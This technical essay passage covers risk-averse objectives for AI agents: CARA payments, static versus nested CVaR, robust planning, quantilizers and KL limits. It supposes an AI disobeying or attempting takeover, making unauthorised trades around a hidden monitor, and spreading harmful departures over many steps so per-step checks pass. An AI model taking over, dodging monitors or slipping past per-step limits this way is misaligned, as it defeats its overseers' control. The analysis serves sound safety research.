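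The sensitivity to large losses also creates a problem if the AI cares about the state of the world. Suppose it values green paperclips and dislikes red ones. At $\alpha = 0.01$, it would give up a near-certain gain of a huge number of green paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. Such an AI might disobey instructions, or attempt a takeover, to prevent a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill reply that it would value making a catastrophe less severe almost as much as preventing one, and that it could use its payments to do so. If it expects to make more than half of catastrophes less severe, it will follow instructions that double the probability of catastrophe. To follow instructions that multiply a very small probability by 1,000, it would need to expect to do so for more than 99.9% of catastrophes.

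Thornley later considered a harder case, in which giving honest advice has a 99% chance of leading to catastrophe, and rebelling has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe before the AI has made any progress towards its goal. To prefer giving honest advice, the AI would need at least a 49.5% chance of "banking" some progress first, for example by making paperclips early. Thornley thinks almost all goals allow this. But the answer depends heavily on the goal, and the paper advises against combining CARA with unconstrained maximisation of welfare.

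### Many small gambles

A common argument against risk aversion is that an agent facing many independent gambles would do better, even by its own standards, to be risk-neutral about each one. A similar argument applies to many copies of an agent that each face one gamble. Thornley and MacAskill cite Samuelson's theorem in reply. If a CARA agent refuses every gamble in an independent set, it also refuses the whole set, so repetition gives it no reason to abandon its caution. Their example AI with $\alpha = 0.01$ would refuse Samuelson's bet whether offered once or 100 times, while the AI with $\alpha$ of one millionth would accept it whether offered once or a million times.

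For independent gambles, it also makes no difference whether a CARA agent judges each gamble separately or looks at its total wealth. Other agents can lose by judging them separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, asked people to make two decisions:

| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gain £2.40 | 25% chance of gaining £10 |
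| Second | Lose £7.50 | 75% chance of losing £10 |

With real money, 28% of participants chose the safe gain and the risky loss. This pair gives a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The risky gain and the safe loss give the same chances of gaining £2.50 and losing £7.50, so that pair is 10 pence better either way. When the laboratory participants saw the four combinations as a single choice, none chose the worse pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that any agent that judges gambles separately can choose a worse combination in this way unless it has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) preferences.

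This protection disappears when the outcomes of the gambles share a cause. Suppose the AI with $\alpha$ of one millionth can make 1,000 unauthorised trades, all of which depend on whether a hidden monitor is switched on. There is a 50% chance that the monitor is on, in which case each trade loses $1,000. Otherwise each gains $2,000. The AI learns whether the monitor was on only at the end. Judged separately, every trade is attractive, so the AI makes all 1,000. Together, however, they are an even bet of losing $1 million or gaining $2 million, which the AI would reject if it applied the same utility function to the total. An AI that took into account the trades it had already made would stop after 231.

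Adding up a separate utility for each payment causes a different problem. Suppose the AI's objective is the sum of the utilities of what it receives in each of 1,000 periods, and a successful takeover would give it vast resources in every period. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and the same probabilities as before, the developer would have to offer $394 in every period instead of just once.

Thornley and MacAskill avoid this in one of their training methods by attaching utility to the running total. They pay the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning, and set each payment so that the increase in the utility of its accumulated wealth is proportional to the reward at that step. If $A_t$ is its wealth after step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward and $\beta$ is a scaling factor, then without discounting

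$$u(A_t) - u(A_{t-1}) = \beta r_t.$$

When the rewards are summed over the run, the intermediate utility terms cancel, so $u(A_T) - u(A_0)$ equals $\beta$ times the total reward. A policy that maximises expected total reward therefore also maximises the expected utility of final wealth. Equal rewards require growing payments. With $\alpha = 0.01$, no initial wealth and a utility increase of 0.1 per step, the first payment is $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. A tenth would have to be infinite, because it would bring utility to its upper limit of 1. The method therefore needs caps on rewards and accumulated wealth, and a small enough $\beta$.

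## The policies that static and nested objectives produce

An agent using a constant entropic risk measure chooses the same actions whether it computes risk at each step or once for the whole run. With CVaR, the two calculations can lead to different actions, and extra caution at one step can make the whole run riskier.

### A cautious choice that raises the total risk

Suppose a task has two steps and the agent uses CVaR at a tail level of 50%. The first step produces a loss of 0 or 10 with equal probability. At the second step, the agent chooses between a sure loss of 4 and a gamble that loses 15 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing.

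If the agent always takes the sure cost, the total is 4 or 14, so the average over the worst half of runs is 14. If it gambles only after a first cost of 10, the total is 4 in 50% of runs, 10 in 40% and 25 in 10%. The static CVaR is then

$$\frac{0.4 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 25}{0.5} = 13.$$

No policy does better than this, but an agent that applies the same measure afresh at the second step won't follow it. At that step the gamble has a CVaR of $0.2 \times 15/0.5 = 6$, so the agent takes the sure 4 whatever happened before.

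| After a first cost of 0 | After a first cost of 10 | Expected total | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure cost | Sure cost | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Sure cost | Gamble | 8.5 | 13 | 16 |
| Gamble | Sure cost | 8.5 | 14.2 | 14 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 8 | 14 | 16 |

A first cost of 10 puts a run in the worst half, so static CVaR averages over all the gamble's outcomes and counts it at its expected cost of 3. A fresh CVaR at the second step averages only the worst half of the gamble's outcomes, which gives 6. Caution keeps the agent's total cost to at most 14, whereas the best static plan costs 25 in one run out of ten. But the cautious choice is worse both in expected cost and by the measure the developer chose for the whole run.

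The same conflict can arise without an early loss. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a two-step problem with a tail level of 10%. Under the best static plan, the worst tenth of runs consists of a 1% chance of losing 2 and a 9% chance of gaining 1, for a CVaR of −0.7. The next best plan has a CVaR of 0. The loss of 2 follows from an action in a state that the agent reaches in at most a tenth of runs. In that state, the action has a CVaR of 2 and the alternative has a CVaR of 0, so the agent abandons its plan.

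### Planning backwards for nested risk

To minimise nested risk, an agent can plan from the last step backwards. Let $V_t(x)$ be the lowest nested risk of the remaining costs when the agent is in state $x$ before step $t$. If $C$ is the cost of the next step and $X'$ is the state that follows, then

$$V_t(x) = \min_a \rho_{x,a}\big(C + V_{t+1}(X')\big),$$

where $\rho_{x,a}$ is the one-step risk measure under the probabilities that follow action $a$ in state $x$. After the last step, $V$ is 0. This is the Bellman recursion of ordinary dynamic programming with a risk measure in place of the expectation. As *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) recounts, Ruszczyński showed that it finds an optimal policy for a task of fixed length. The one-step measure must depend on the history only through the current state.

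In the example, the second step has a value of 4 in either case, so the first step has a CVaR of 14. The cost of the first step does not affect the second choice, because by translation invariance a cost of 10 already incurred adds 10 to the risk of both options. An overseer can therefore check a nested agent's choice without knowing the run's cost so far.

By the dual form, the same recursion describes planning against an opponent who changes the probabilities at every step:

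$$V_t(x) = \min_a \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}(x,a)} \mathbb{E}_q\big[C + V_{t+1}(X')\big].$$

With CVaR at 50%, the opponent can double the probability of any next outcome. It makes a first loss of 10 certain and, if the agent gambles, raises the chance of losing 15 from 0.2 to 0.4.

This is a robust Markov decision process, in which the planner has a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action and prepares for the worst of them. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proves that the recursion gives the correct worst-case value when the sets are rectangular, meaning that an opponent's choice of probabilities at one state and action doesn't restrict its later choices. The best policy then needs no randomisation and depends only on the current state and the time. Nilim and El Ghaoui, working on aircraft routing, independently built such sets from confidence regions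 around estimated probabilities. They showed that planning with these sets takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. Iyengar credits them for this but argues that they had not recognised that their recursion also needed rectangularity.

Rectangularity is often unrealistic. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a package repository is compromised. The repository is either compromised for the whole run or not at all, but a rectangular opponent can compromise it for just the downloads that matter most. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that letting the opponent choose separately in each state can lead to highly conservative policies. They also note that planning with unrestricted uncertainty sets is intractable, so some structure is necessary.

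Another way to restrain the opponent is to let the agent learn. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) applies nested CVaR only to uncertainty about the model and uses ordinary expectations for chance events within it. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each step, so evidence that the repository is sound leaves the opponent less to exploit. But its beliefs must then be part of the state, and the exact solution grows so quickly with the number of steps that Lin and colleagues use an approximation.

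### Tracking a target for static CVaR

An agent that minimises static CVaR needs to remember its past costs. In the two-step example, it has the same options after a first cost of 0 as after a first cost of 10, but the best plan chooses differently in the two cases. A policy that depends only on the current options must act the same way in both, and its CVaR can't be lower than 14. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a mixture of two policies never has a CVaR below the average of their CVaRs.

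Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, restore a recursion by using the earlier formula for CVaR, the minimum of $r + \tfrac{1}{a}\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-r,0)]$ over a threshold $r$, which here serves as a target. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which its total cost exceeds the target. It can do this by subtracting each cost from the target as it goes along, much as it could draw down a budget. If $W_t(x,r)$ is the lowest expected overshoot from state $x$ with $r$ of the target left, then

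$$W_t(x,r) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[W_{t+1}(X',\, r-C)\big].$$

After the last step, $W$ is 0 if the remaining target is positive and otherwise equals the overshoot. The agent needs nothing from its history beyond the current state and the remaining target. The planner solves this problem for different starting targets and keeps the target that gives the lowest CVaR.

In the example, the agent gambles at the second step if less than 1.25 of the target remains and takes the sure cost if between 1.25 and 15 remains. Any starting target from 4 to 10 leads to the best plan. With a target of 8, a first cost of 0 leaves 8, so the agent takes the sure cost, while a first cost of 10 leaves −2, so the agent gambles.

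Finding the right starting target can be hard. Bäuerle and Ott point out that testing each candidate requires solving a complete planning problem, and that the function to minimise is generally not convex. It is not convex even in the two-step example, where every starting target from 11.25 to 14 gives a value of 14. A search that starts at 12 and tries only small changes may stop there and return the policy that always takes the sure cost.

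The policies can differ much more than in this example. Bäuerle and Ott simulate a gambler who starts with 5 units of capital and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning, and can bet any whole number of units up to their full capital. At a tail level of 87.7%, the static agent bets everything each time and ends with 160 or nothing. At 2.5%, it never bets. At 50.8%, it bets more moderately, and its final capital averages 12.3 in the worst 50.8% of runs.

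A nested CVaR agent bets either everything or nothing here, because each game offers the same odds in proportion to its capital. At a tail level of 50.8%, the opponent can raise the chance of losing a game from 20% to only 39%. The game still looks favourable, so the agent bets everything five times. It ends with nothing in 67% of runs, so its final capital averages 0 in the worst 50.8%. At tail levels below 40%, it doesn't bet. The nested agent was more cautious in the two-step task, but it is reckless here because a single loss ruins it and the opponent can use only one game's worth of extra probability to cause that loss.

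### Behaviour above and below the target

Once the static agent has passed its target, every further unit of cost adds one unit to the overshoot, so the agent minimises expected cost and ignores risk. Suppose it has passed its target by breaking a build, and can choose between a repair that costs 11 and a shortcut with a 1% chance of costing 1,000. The shortcut has an expected cost of 10, so the agent takes it. An early accident thus removes the agent's caution about a much larger one. This behaviour correctly minimises static CVaR, but few developers would want it from an agent that has just caused damage.

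If the agent's total cost is so far below its target that even the worst remaining costs would not push it over, the agent is indifferent between all its actions. Even before that point, it may be indifferent between a low-cost action and a wasteful one. In the example with a target of 8, the agent could incur a cost of 8 instead of 4 after a first cost of 0, and the static CVaR would still be 13. Rigter shows that several policies can share the lowest CVaR, and gives an algorithm that picks the one with the best expected value among them. This prevents the waste, but the agent is still risk-neutral above the target.

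### The shortcut through tail levels

The remaining target can take any value, so the recursion requires a lot of computation for large problems. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the tail level instead. That level always lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can cover it with a grid.

The method starts from a correct rule for evaluating a fixed policy. The opponent multiplies the probability of each next state by some factor of at most $1/a$, and the tail level in that state changes by the same factor. In the two-step example, the opponent doubles the probability of a first cost of 10, so the tail level after it rises from 50% to 100%. CVaR at 100% is the expected cost, so the gamble counts for only 3. Chow and colleagues extended this rule to planning by letting the agent choose the best action at every tail level and working backwards. Many later papers adopted the method, including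 work on automated driving.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the method can fail no matter how fine the grid is. In their counterexample, stated here in terms of gains with a tail level of 50%, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state it gains 10. In the other it chooses between a gain of 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6. Its average gain in the worst half of cases is 0 if it declines the gamble and −14 if it accepts. The best possible value is 0, but the method returns 4.

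The error comes from the order of the choices. In the backward calculation, the opponent first chooses how much probability to put on the state with the gamble, and the agent then picks the best action for that probability. At 60%, both actions give 4. The gamble gives more than 4 at any higher probability, and declining gives more than 4 at any lower one, so the opponent can't push the value below 4. But the real agent has one policy, and the opponent can choose the worst probability for that policy. If the agent declines, the opponent puts all the probability on the state with the gamble, which reduces the value to 0.

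The mistake makes the agent look safer than it is. Feinberg and Ding (2022), in *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*, describe the true static CVaR as the result of an opponent who may need to know the agent's future decisions. They propose treating the method's output as a separate objective, in which the opponent lacks this knowledge. The new objective is time-consistent. However, when outcomes are measured as costs, it is never higher than static CVaR, so keeping it under a limit doesn't guarantee that static CVaR is under that limit too.

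Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to policies whose actions depend on the tail level. For such a policy, the method gives the correct CVaR only if the opponent's worst reweighting of complete runs fits the tail levels at which the agent would take those actions. They analyse a version of the counterexample in which the policy declines the gamble at tail levels up to 50% and accepts it above that. The method leaves the level at 50%, so the agent declines. The opponent's worst response is then to double the probability of the state where the gamble is offered, but this raises the tail level there to 100%, at which the policy would accept. No set of tail levels fits both the opponent's response and the agent's action. This conflict can't arise when a policy's actions don't depend on the tail level, which explains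 why the rule works for evaluating fixed policies.

The method was also supposed to produce a single policy that would be optimal for every starting tail level. Godbout and Durand prove that such a policy may not exist. In their example, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% require three different actions in the same state, although the tail level on reaching that state is 50% each time. They recommend training a separate policy for each starting level, as methods that track costs against a target already do. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample doesn't affect those methods. They also show that a similar shortcut does work for VaR.

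### Learning the risks from experience

Most of these planning methods assume that the agent knows the probabilities. If it has to learn them, long tasks can be much harder than short ones. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, study an agent that maximises a quantile of its total reward, the equivalent of minimising VaR. They bound how far the agent falls short of the best policy, added up over all its attempts. For a task of $H$ steps, the bound contains the factor

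$$\left(\frac{2}{\kappa}\right)^{H+1},$$

where $\kappa$ is at most 1 and measures how sharply the distribution of outcomes jumps at its quantiles. A small $\kappa$ means that a small error in the estimated probabilities can move the quantile a long way. With $\kappa = 0.1$, every extra step multiplies the factor by 20, and for ten steps it is about $2 \times 10^{14}$. This is an upper bound, and Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth is avoidable.

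Nested CVaR, by contrast, is hard to learn because it can depend heavily on what happens after several rare events in a row. In the earlier example with ten safeguards, each with a 5% chance of failing, an agent would need about 500 billion runs on average to see nine failures in a row once. Many algorithms also simulate extra next steps from every state the agent visits, which takes a lot of computation and is often impossible outside a simulator. Coache and colleagues avoid the extra simulation by training neural networks on complete runs, with a score that is best when the network's risk estimate is correct. But their networks still have to learn about rare events from whatever runs are available.

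### Tasks without an end

Some agents have no final step, such as one that maintains a server indefinitely. A common solution is to discount later costs, multiplying a cost $t$ steps away by $\beta^t$ for some $\beta$ below 1. An agent that tracks a target with Bäuerle and Ott's method must then divide the remaining target by $\beta$ after every step. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.99, each step can cost at most 1, and the usual cost is 0.4. A remaining target of 40 would stay constant. If the agent has 50 left, the surplus over 40 grows by about 1% per step, and after about 180 steps the agent is indifferent between all its actions. If it has 30 left, the target eventually falls below zero and the agent becomes risk-neutral.

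Discounting also makes stepwise and static entropic risk differ. Measured from the start, the agent's risk parameter for a cost at step $t$ is $\gamma\beta^t$, but an agent that measures risk afresh at that step uses $\gamma$. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* recommends nested measures for this reason.

Rojas and Lee argue that neither static nor nested risk suits an agent that must keep learning forever. A static measure over an endless run would require unlimited memory, and one over a fixed period would ignore everything afterwards. Their objection to nested risk, that time consistency prevents new observations from changing which of two options is riskier, is weaker. Time consistency only rules out a ranking today that conflicts with the ranking in every state tomorrow, so an agent can still reverse its ranking in some of those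 states.

Their alternative is an ergodic risk measure, which the agent can estimate accurately from a recent stretch of experience. The main example is the long-run average of each step's CVaR. In small experiments, an agent with this objective moved to a safer state when its tail level fell, and found the better state again when the rewards changed. But the average depends only on single-step losses, so it scores losses the same whether they arrive one at a time or all at once. When the agent chooses its own policy, the theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible harm.

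### Replanning, anticipation and commitment

An agent with a static CVaR objective can handle its own changes of mind in different ways. Suppose it can decline the two-step task at the start for a sure cost of 13.5.

| Agent | CVaR it expects from the task | What it does | CVaR it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replans at every step | 13 | Starts, then always takes the sure cost | 14 |
| Anticipates its replanning | 14 | Declines the task | 13.5 |
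| Keeps to its first plan | 13 | Starts, and gambles after a first cost of 10 | 13 |

The agent that replans starts the task because of a plan it won't carry out. The agent that anticipates this avoids the mistake, but it would give up as much as 0.5 to bind itself to the plan. Anticipation can also do harm, as it did for the agent that refused Samuelson's 100 bets because it could stop at any time. Bäuerle and Ott refer to work by Björk and Murgoci that treats such problems as a game, in effect between the agent and its later selves.

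A nested agent has no reason to bind itself. It assesses this task at 14, so it would decline it too, but it doesn't always agree with a static agent that anticipates its own replanning. The two agents choose differently in the earlier example of three coin flips or a sure cost of 2.5, even though that choice involves no later decisions to anticipate.

To keep to its first plan, an agent must carry the remaining target from step to step instead of restarting the calculation with the original tail level. Bäuerle and Ott note that a plan stays consistent if the decision maker fixes the target at the start and treats that target as the choice of how cautious to be. This answers part of the practical objection to Machina's view, since for CVaR one number can replace the record of every risk the agent has faced. Coache and colleagues describe the policies that reinforcement learning finds for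 static measures as precommitment strategies. Once trained, such a policy can keep to its plan without recalculating anything if its inputs include the costs so far.

An overseer who looks only at the second step sees an agent that has just lost 10 and now takes a gamble with a CVaR of 6 instead of a certain loss of 4. This looks the same as chasing losses. If the overseer adds a stepwise test that blocks any action with a CVaR above 5, the agent has to take the certain loss, and the CVaR of the whole run rises from 13 to 14.

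## Staying close to a trusted policy, per action or over the whole task

All the limits so far require an estimate of how harmful an action may be. A developer who has no such estimate can instead keep the agent close to a base policy that imitates people, on the grounds that those people rarely cause disasters. This limit can also apply to each action or to the whole run, and over ten steps the two guarantees can differ by a factor of a billion.

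### Quantilizers and CVaR

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A $q$-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction $q$ of the base policy's probability. If the base policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability $\pi_0(a)/q$ when it lies fully within this fraction. An action on the edge gets whatever probability is left, and all lower-ranked actions get none. At $q = 1$ the agent imitates the base policy. As $q$ shrinks, it comes closer to always taking the best action that the base policy ever takes.

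The utility function may leave out something important, so let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the cost it misses. Since no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

This guarantee holds for every non-negative cost, including costs nobody has thought of. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives two examples: the average cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base policy, and the average cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If the whole cost falls on one action, the guarantee holds only if the agent is at most $1/q$ times as likely as the base policy to take that action. Any action could be the costly one, so this limit applies to all of them, and the agent does best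 by raising the probabilities of the top-ranked actions to the limit.

The dual form already gave a tighter bound, the base policy's CVaR at level $q$. This is the exact worst case, because a utility function that happens to rank the most costly actions first makes the quantilizer pick only from the costliest fraction $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \mathrm{CVaR}_q(c) \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

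Suppose the base policy's actions have the same costs as in the invented task at the start, with an average of 2.8. With $q = 0.05$, multiplying the average by $1/q$ gives a bound of 56, while CVaR gives 46. With $q = 0.01$, the bounds are 280 and 100, and no action costs more than 100. If an action's cost depends on chance, $c(a)$ is its expected cost, because the quantilizer can choose the action but not the outcome.

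### Quantilizing each step or the whole run

A quantilizer can choose a whole policy at the start by ranking the policies that the base distribution might produce and picking from the top fraction $q$. The same proof shows that the expected total cost rises by a factor of at most $1/q$, and the exact worst case is a static CVaR. The agent can instead quantilize separately at each step. A run of $T$ steps can then become $(1/q)^T$ times as likely, and the worst case is a nested CVaR that takes ordinary expectations over chance events outside the agent's control.

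With $q = 0.1$ and ten steps, a quantilizer over whole policies can make harm at most 10 times as likely as it is under the base policy, while a stepwise quantilizer can make it up to ten billion times as likely. Suppose that harm requires one particular action at each step, and that the base policy takes each of these actions 10% of the time, so it causes harm once in ten billion runs. If the utility function ranks those ten actions highest, the stepwise quantilizer causes harm in every run, while the quantilizer over whole policies causes it at most once in a billion runs. By the product rule for CVaR, the stepwise version would need $q = 0.1^{1/10}$, or about 79%, to limit the overall increase to a factor of 10.

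Quantilizing at every step is sometimes less risky than quantilizing over whole policies, just as nested CVaR is not always higher. If the base policy's own actions cause the catastrophe in the earlier 100-step task, the worst-case chance of catastrophe is 87% for a stepwise 0.05-quantilizer and 100% for one that chooses among whole policies.

Quantilizing over whole runs gives a stronger guarantee than quantilizing at each step, but it can perform much worse. Suppose the base policy picks a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 at each of 100 steps, and the agent's utility is the sum. Imitating the base policy scores 50 on average. A 0.1-quantilizer averages 95 if it chooses at every step, but only about 55 if it chooses among whole sequences, because high and low picks within a sequence mostly cancel out and even the top tenth of totals lies close to the average.

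Language-model developers face a similar choice with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from a base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. No answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely, which is also the guarantee of a $1/n$-quantilizer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses rewards that add up over independent symbols and finds that selecting whole blocks becomes inefficient as the blocks get longer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that selecting block by block generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and closeness to the base model with an $n$ ten times smaller. But selecting block by block can have a much worse worst case. Taking the best of 40 complete answers can make a bad answer at most 40 times as likely, whereas taking the best of 4 in each of ten blocks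 can make it about a million times as likely.

### When stepwise quantilizing is safe

Stepwise quantilizing has a much better guarantee if the base policy is safe from every position the agent might reach. Suppose that costs add up over steps, and that after every history $h$ the base policy's expected cost at the next step is at most $\kappa$. Quantilizing that step raises the figure to at most $\kappa/q$, and adding up the steps gives

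$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C_1 + \cdots + C_T] \le \frac{T\kappa}{q}.$$

The bound on the total chance of harm grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$. If the base policy has at most a 0.01% chance of causing harm at any step, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 0.1% chance per step, and so at most a 10% chance over 100 steps.

The words "after every history" matter as much here as they did for a cap on the chance of harm. In the example with ten harmful actions, the base policy's next step is harmless on average at the start, but after nine of the actions it has a 10% chance of completing the harm. So $\kappa$ is 0.1, and the bound on the chance of harm is 10, which is useless. The base policy almost never reaches that position itself, so its good record gives no evidence about what it would do there. An imitator has the same problem when small errors lead it away from its demonstrations.

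Harm from a combination of actions can be hard to notice. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base policy is equally likely to do either. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the resulting file as a program. An agent that chooses its trades to encode a dangerous program makes each trade with at most twice the probability that the base policy would. If the developer assumes that costs add up over trades, this agent looks at most twice as costly as the base policy. Quantilizing each trade independently for profit wouldn't produce such a file except by chance, but the assumption of additive costs doesn't rule it out.

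*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises more basic doubts about where a trusted distribution comes from and how to choose $q$. Lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI answers a related worry by arguing that an agent will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unusual under the base policy. This argument is stronger for whole policies than for single steps, because an agent can delegate through several fairly ordinary actions.

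### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control is a middle way between trusting each step and evaluating whole policies without any structure. It applies to Markov decision processes and assumes that the hidden cost is a penalty on the states the agent visits. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. If the base policy's expected penalty is at most $\eta$, the worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state whose share has grown most. The agent therefore maximises

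$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_{\pi_0}(s)},$$

where $R$ is the visible reward. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time in states where it edits credentials and the agent spends 2%, the agent must allow for a penalty of $20\eta$.

Because the formula compares the states the agent reaches, it detects a series of small departures that leads to unusual states. The best policy needs only the current state and the time, or only the state under geometric discounting, though it may have to randomise. A computer can find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. However, the state must record whatever makes a combination harmful. In the trading example, it would have to include the file on the other computer, and the number of possible files is astronomical.

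Another of Kosoy's proposals has the agent quantilize repeatedly over short stretches of a task. A critic objected that an agent with a distant goal, such as turning off the stars, would rate each action by how much it helps, and that many individually acceptable actions would lead to that goal. Kosoy replied that the agent has no distant goal and is scored only on how good the user thinks the position is at the end of each stretch. In chess, it would look for a few moves that lead to a position the user likes but would need luck to reach. Repeating this should produce much better play than the user's, though worse than an unrestricted program's. The critic accepted this but pointed out that the scheme relies heavily on the user's evaluations. This is a weakness in chess, because a computer may find many positions that look good to people for the wrong reasons.

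The broader objection is that individually likely actions can form an unlikely policy. The concern is how much likelier the agent makes a sequence of actions than the base policy does, not low probability alone, since any exact sequence of 100 coin flips is improbable. A planner can avoid the problem by splitting a task into independent parts, but few tasks split exactly. With an approximate split, it could generate complete plans, calculate how likely each is under the base policy, and reject some to correct the proportions. This works only if the approximate method can generate every plan that the exact one can.

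### Carey's experiments

The quantilizer's guarantee fails if the utility function can omit benefits as well as costs. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000. These effects cancel out under imitation, but a 0.5-quantilizer may choose only from the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If only the hidden losses have a limit, either imitation or plain optimisation has the best guarantee.

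Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent saw a proxy for the true reward:

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human episodes | What an optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
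| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between bumpers |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked complete human episodes by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. Because the ranking is over complete episodes, this approximates whole-run quantilizing, although the network acts one step at a time.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimisers in all three tasks. They improved substantially on imitation only in Hopper at $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, so Carey's statement that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong. Only Video Pinball met the conditions of the guarantee, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. The amount of data may be one reason, since the top 1% is about 38 episodes in Hopper but only four games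 in Video Pinball. None of the experiments compared stepwise and whole-run quantilizing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses tasks with many steps, but its bounds depend heavily on assumptions about, for example, how common high-reward states are.

### KL divergence adds up over steps

Most developers of language models keep them close to a base model with a limit or penalty on KL divergence:

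$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The KL divergence from the trusted policy is the average logarithm, in nats, of how much likelier the agent is than the trusted policy to take the actions it takes. A $q$-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most $\ln(1/q)$, which is 2.3 nats for $q = 0.1$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which many papers had treated as its exact value. For example, if the trusted policy has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, however large $n$ is.

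The divergence of a whole run follows from that of its steps. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The environment responds to a given history in the same way whichever policy is acting, so its terms cancel when we divide one policy's probability by the other's. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over the agent's runs gives the chain rule:

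$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_{\pi_0}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\,|\,h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,h_t))\big].$$

If the KL divergence from the trusted policy is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, after every history, then it is at most $T\varepsilon$ over a run of $T$ steps. Per-step and whole-run KL limits are therefore on the same scale, as with entropic risk. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that, when symbols are independent and rewards are additive, optimising with a KL penalty gives the same trade-off between reward and divergence whether it is done symbol by symbol or on the whole sequence.

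Now take an event that has probability $p_0$ under the base policy and $p$ under the agent. Looking only at whether the event happens can't increase the divergence, so if the whole run's divergence is at most $K$,

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \le K, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p \le \frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p_0)}.$$

Suppose the base policy causes a disaster with probability $e^{-50}$, or about 2 in $10^{22}$. An agent can make the disaster certain with a KL divergence of 50 nats from the base policy, by acting as the base policy does in the runs where the disaster happens. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, twice what the agent needs. A limit of 10 nats on the whole run keeps the disaster's probability to at most 21%.

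The per-token limit can fail in this way if the departure is spread over many tokens. Suppose the base policy chooses evenly between two wordings at every token, and harm follows if the first wording appears at least 5,484 times in 10,000 tokens, which has a probability of about $e^{-50}$ under the base policy. An agent that chooses the first wording 57% of the time stays under a limit of 0.01 nats at every token and is almost certain to cause the harm. If the harm were equally unlikely under the base policy but depended on a single token at one fixed place, the same limit would keep its probability to about 0.025%.

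### How weak an average limit can be

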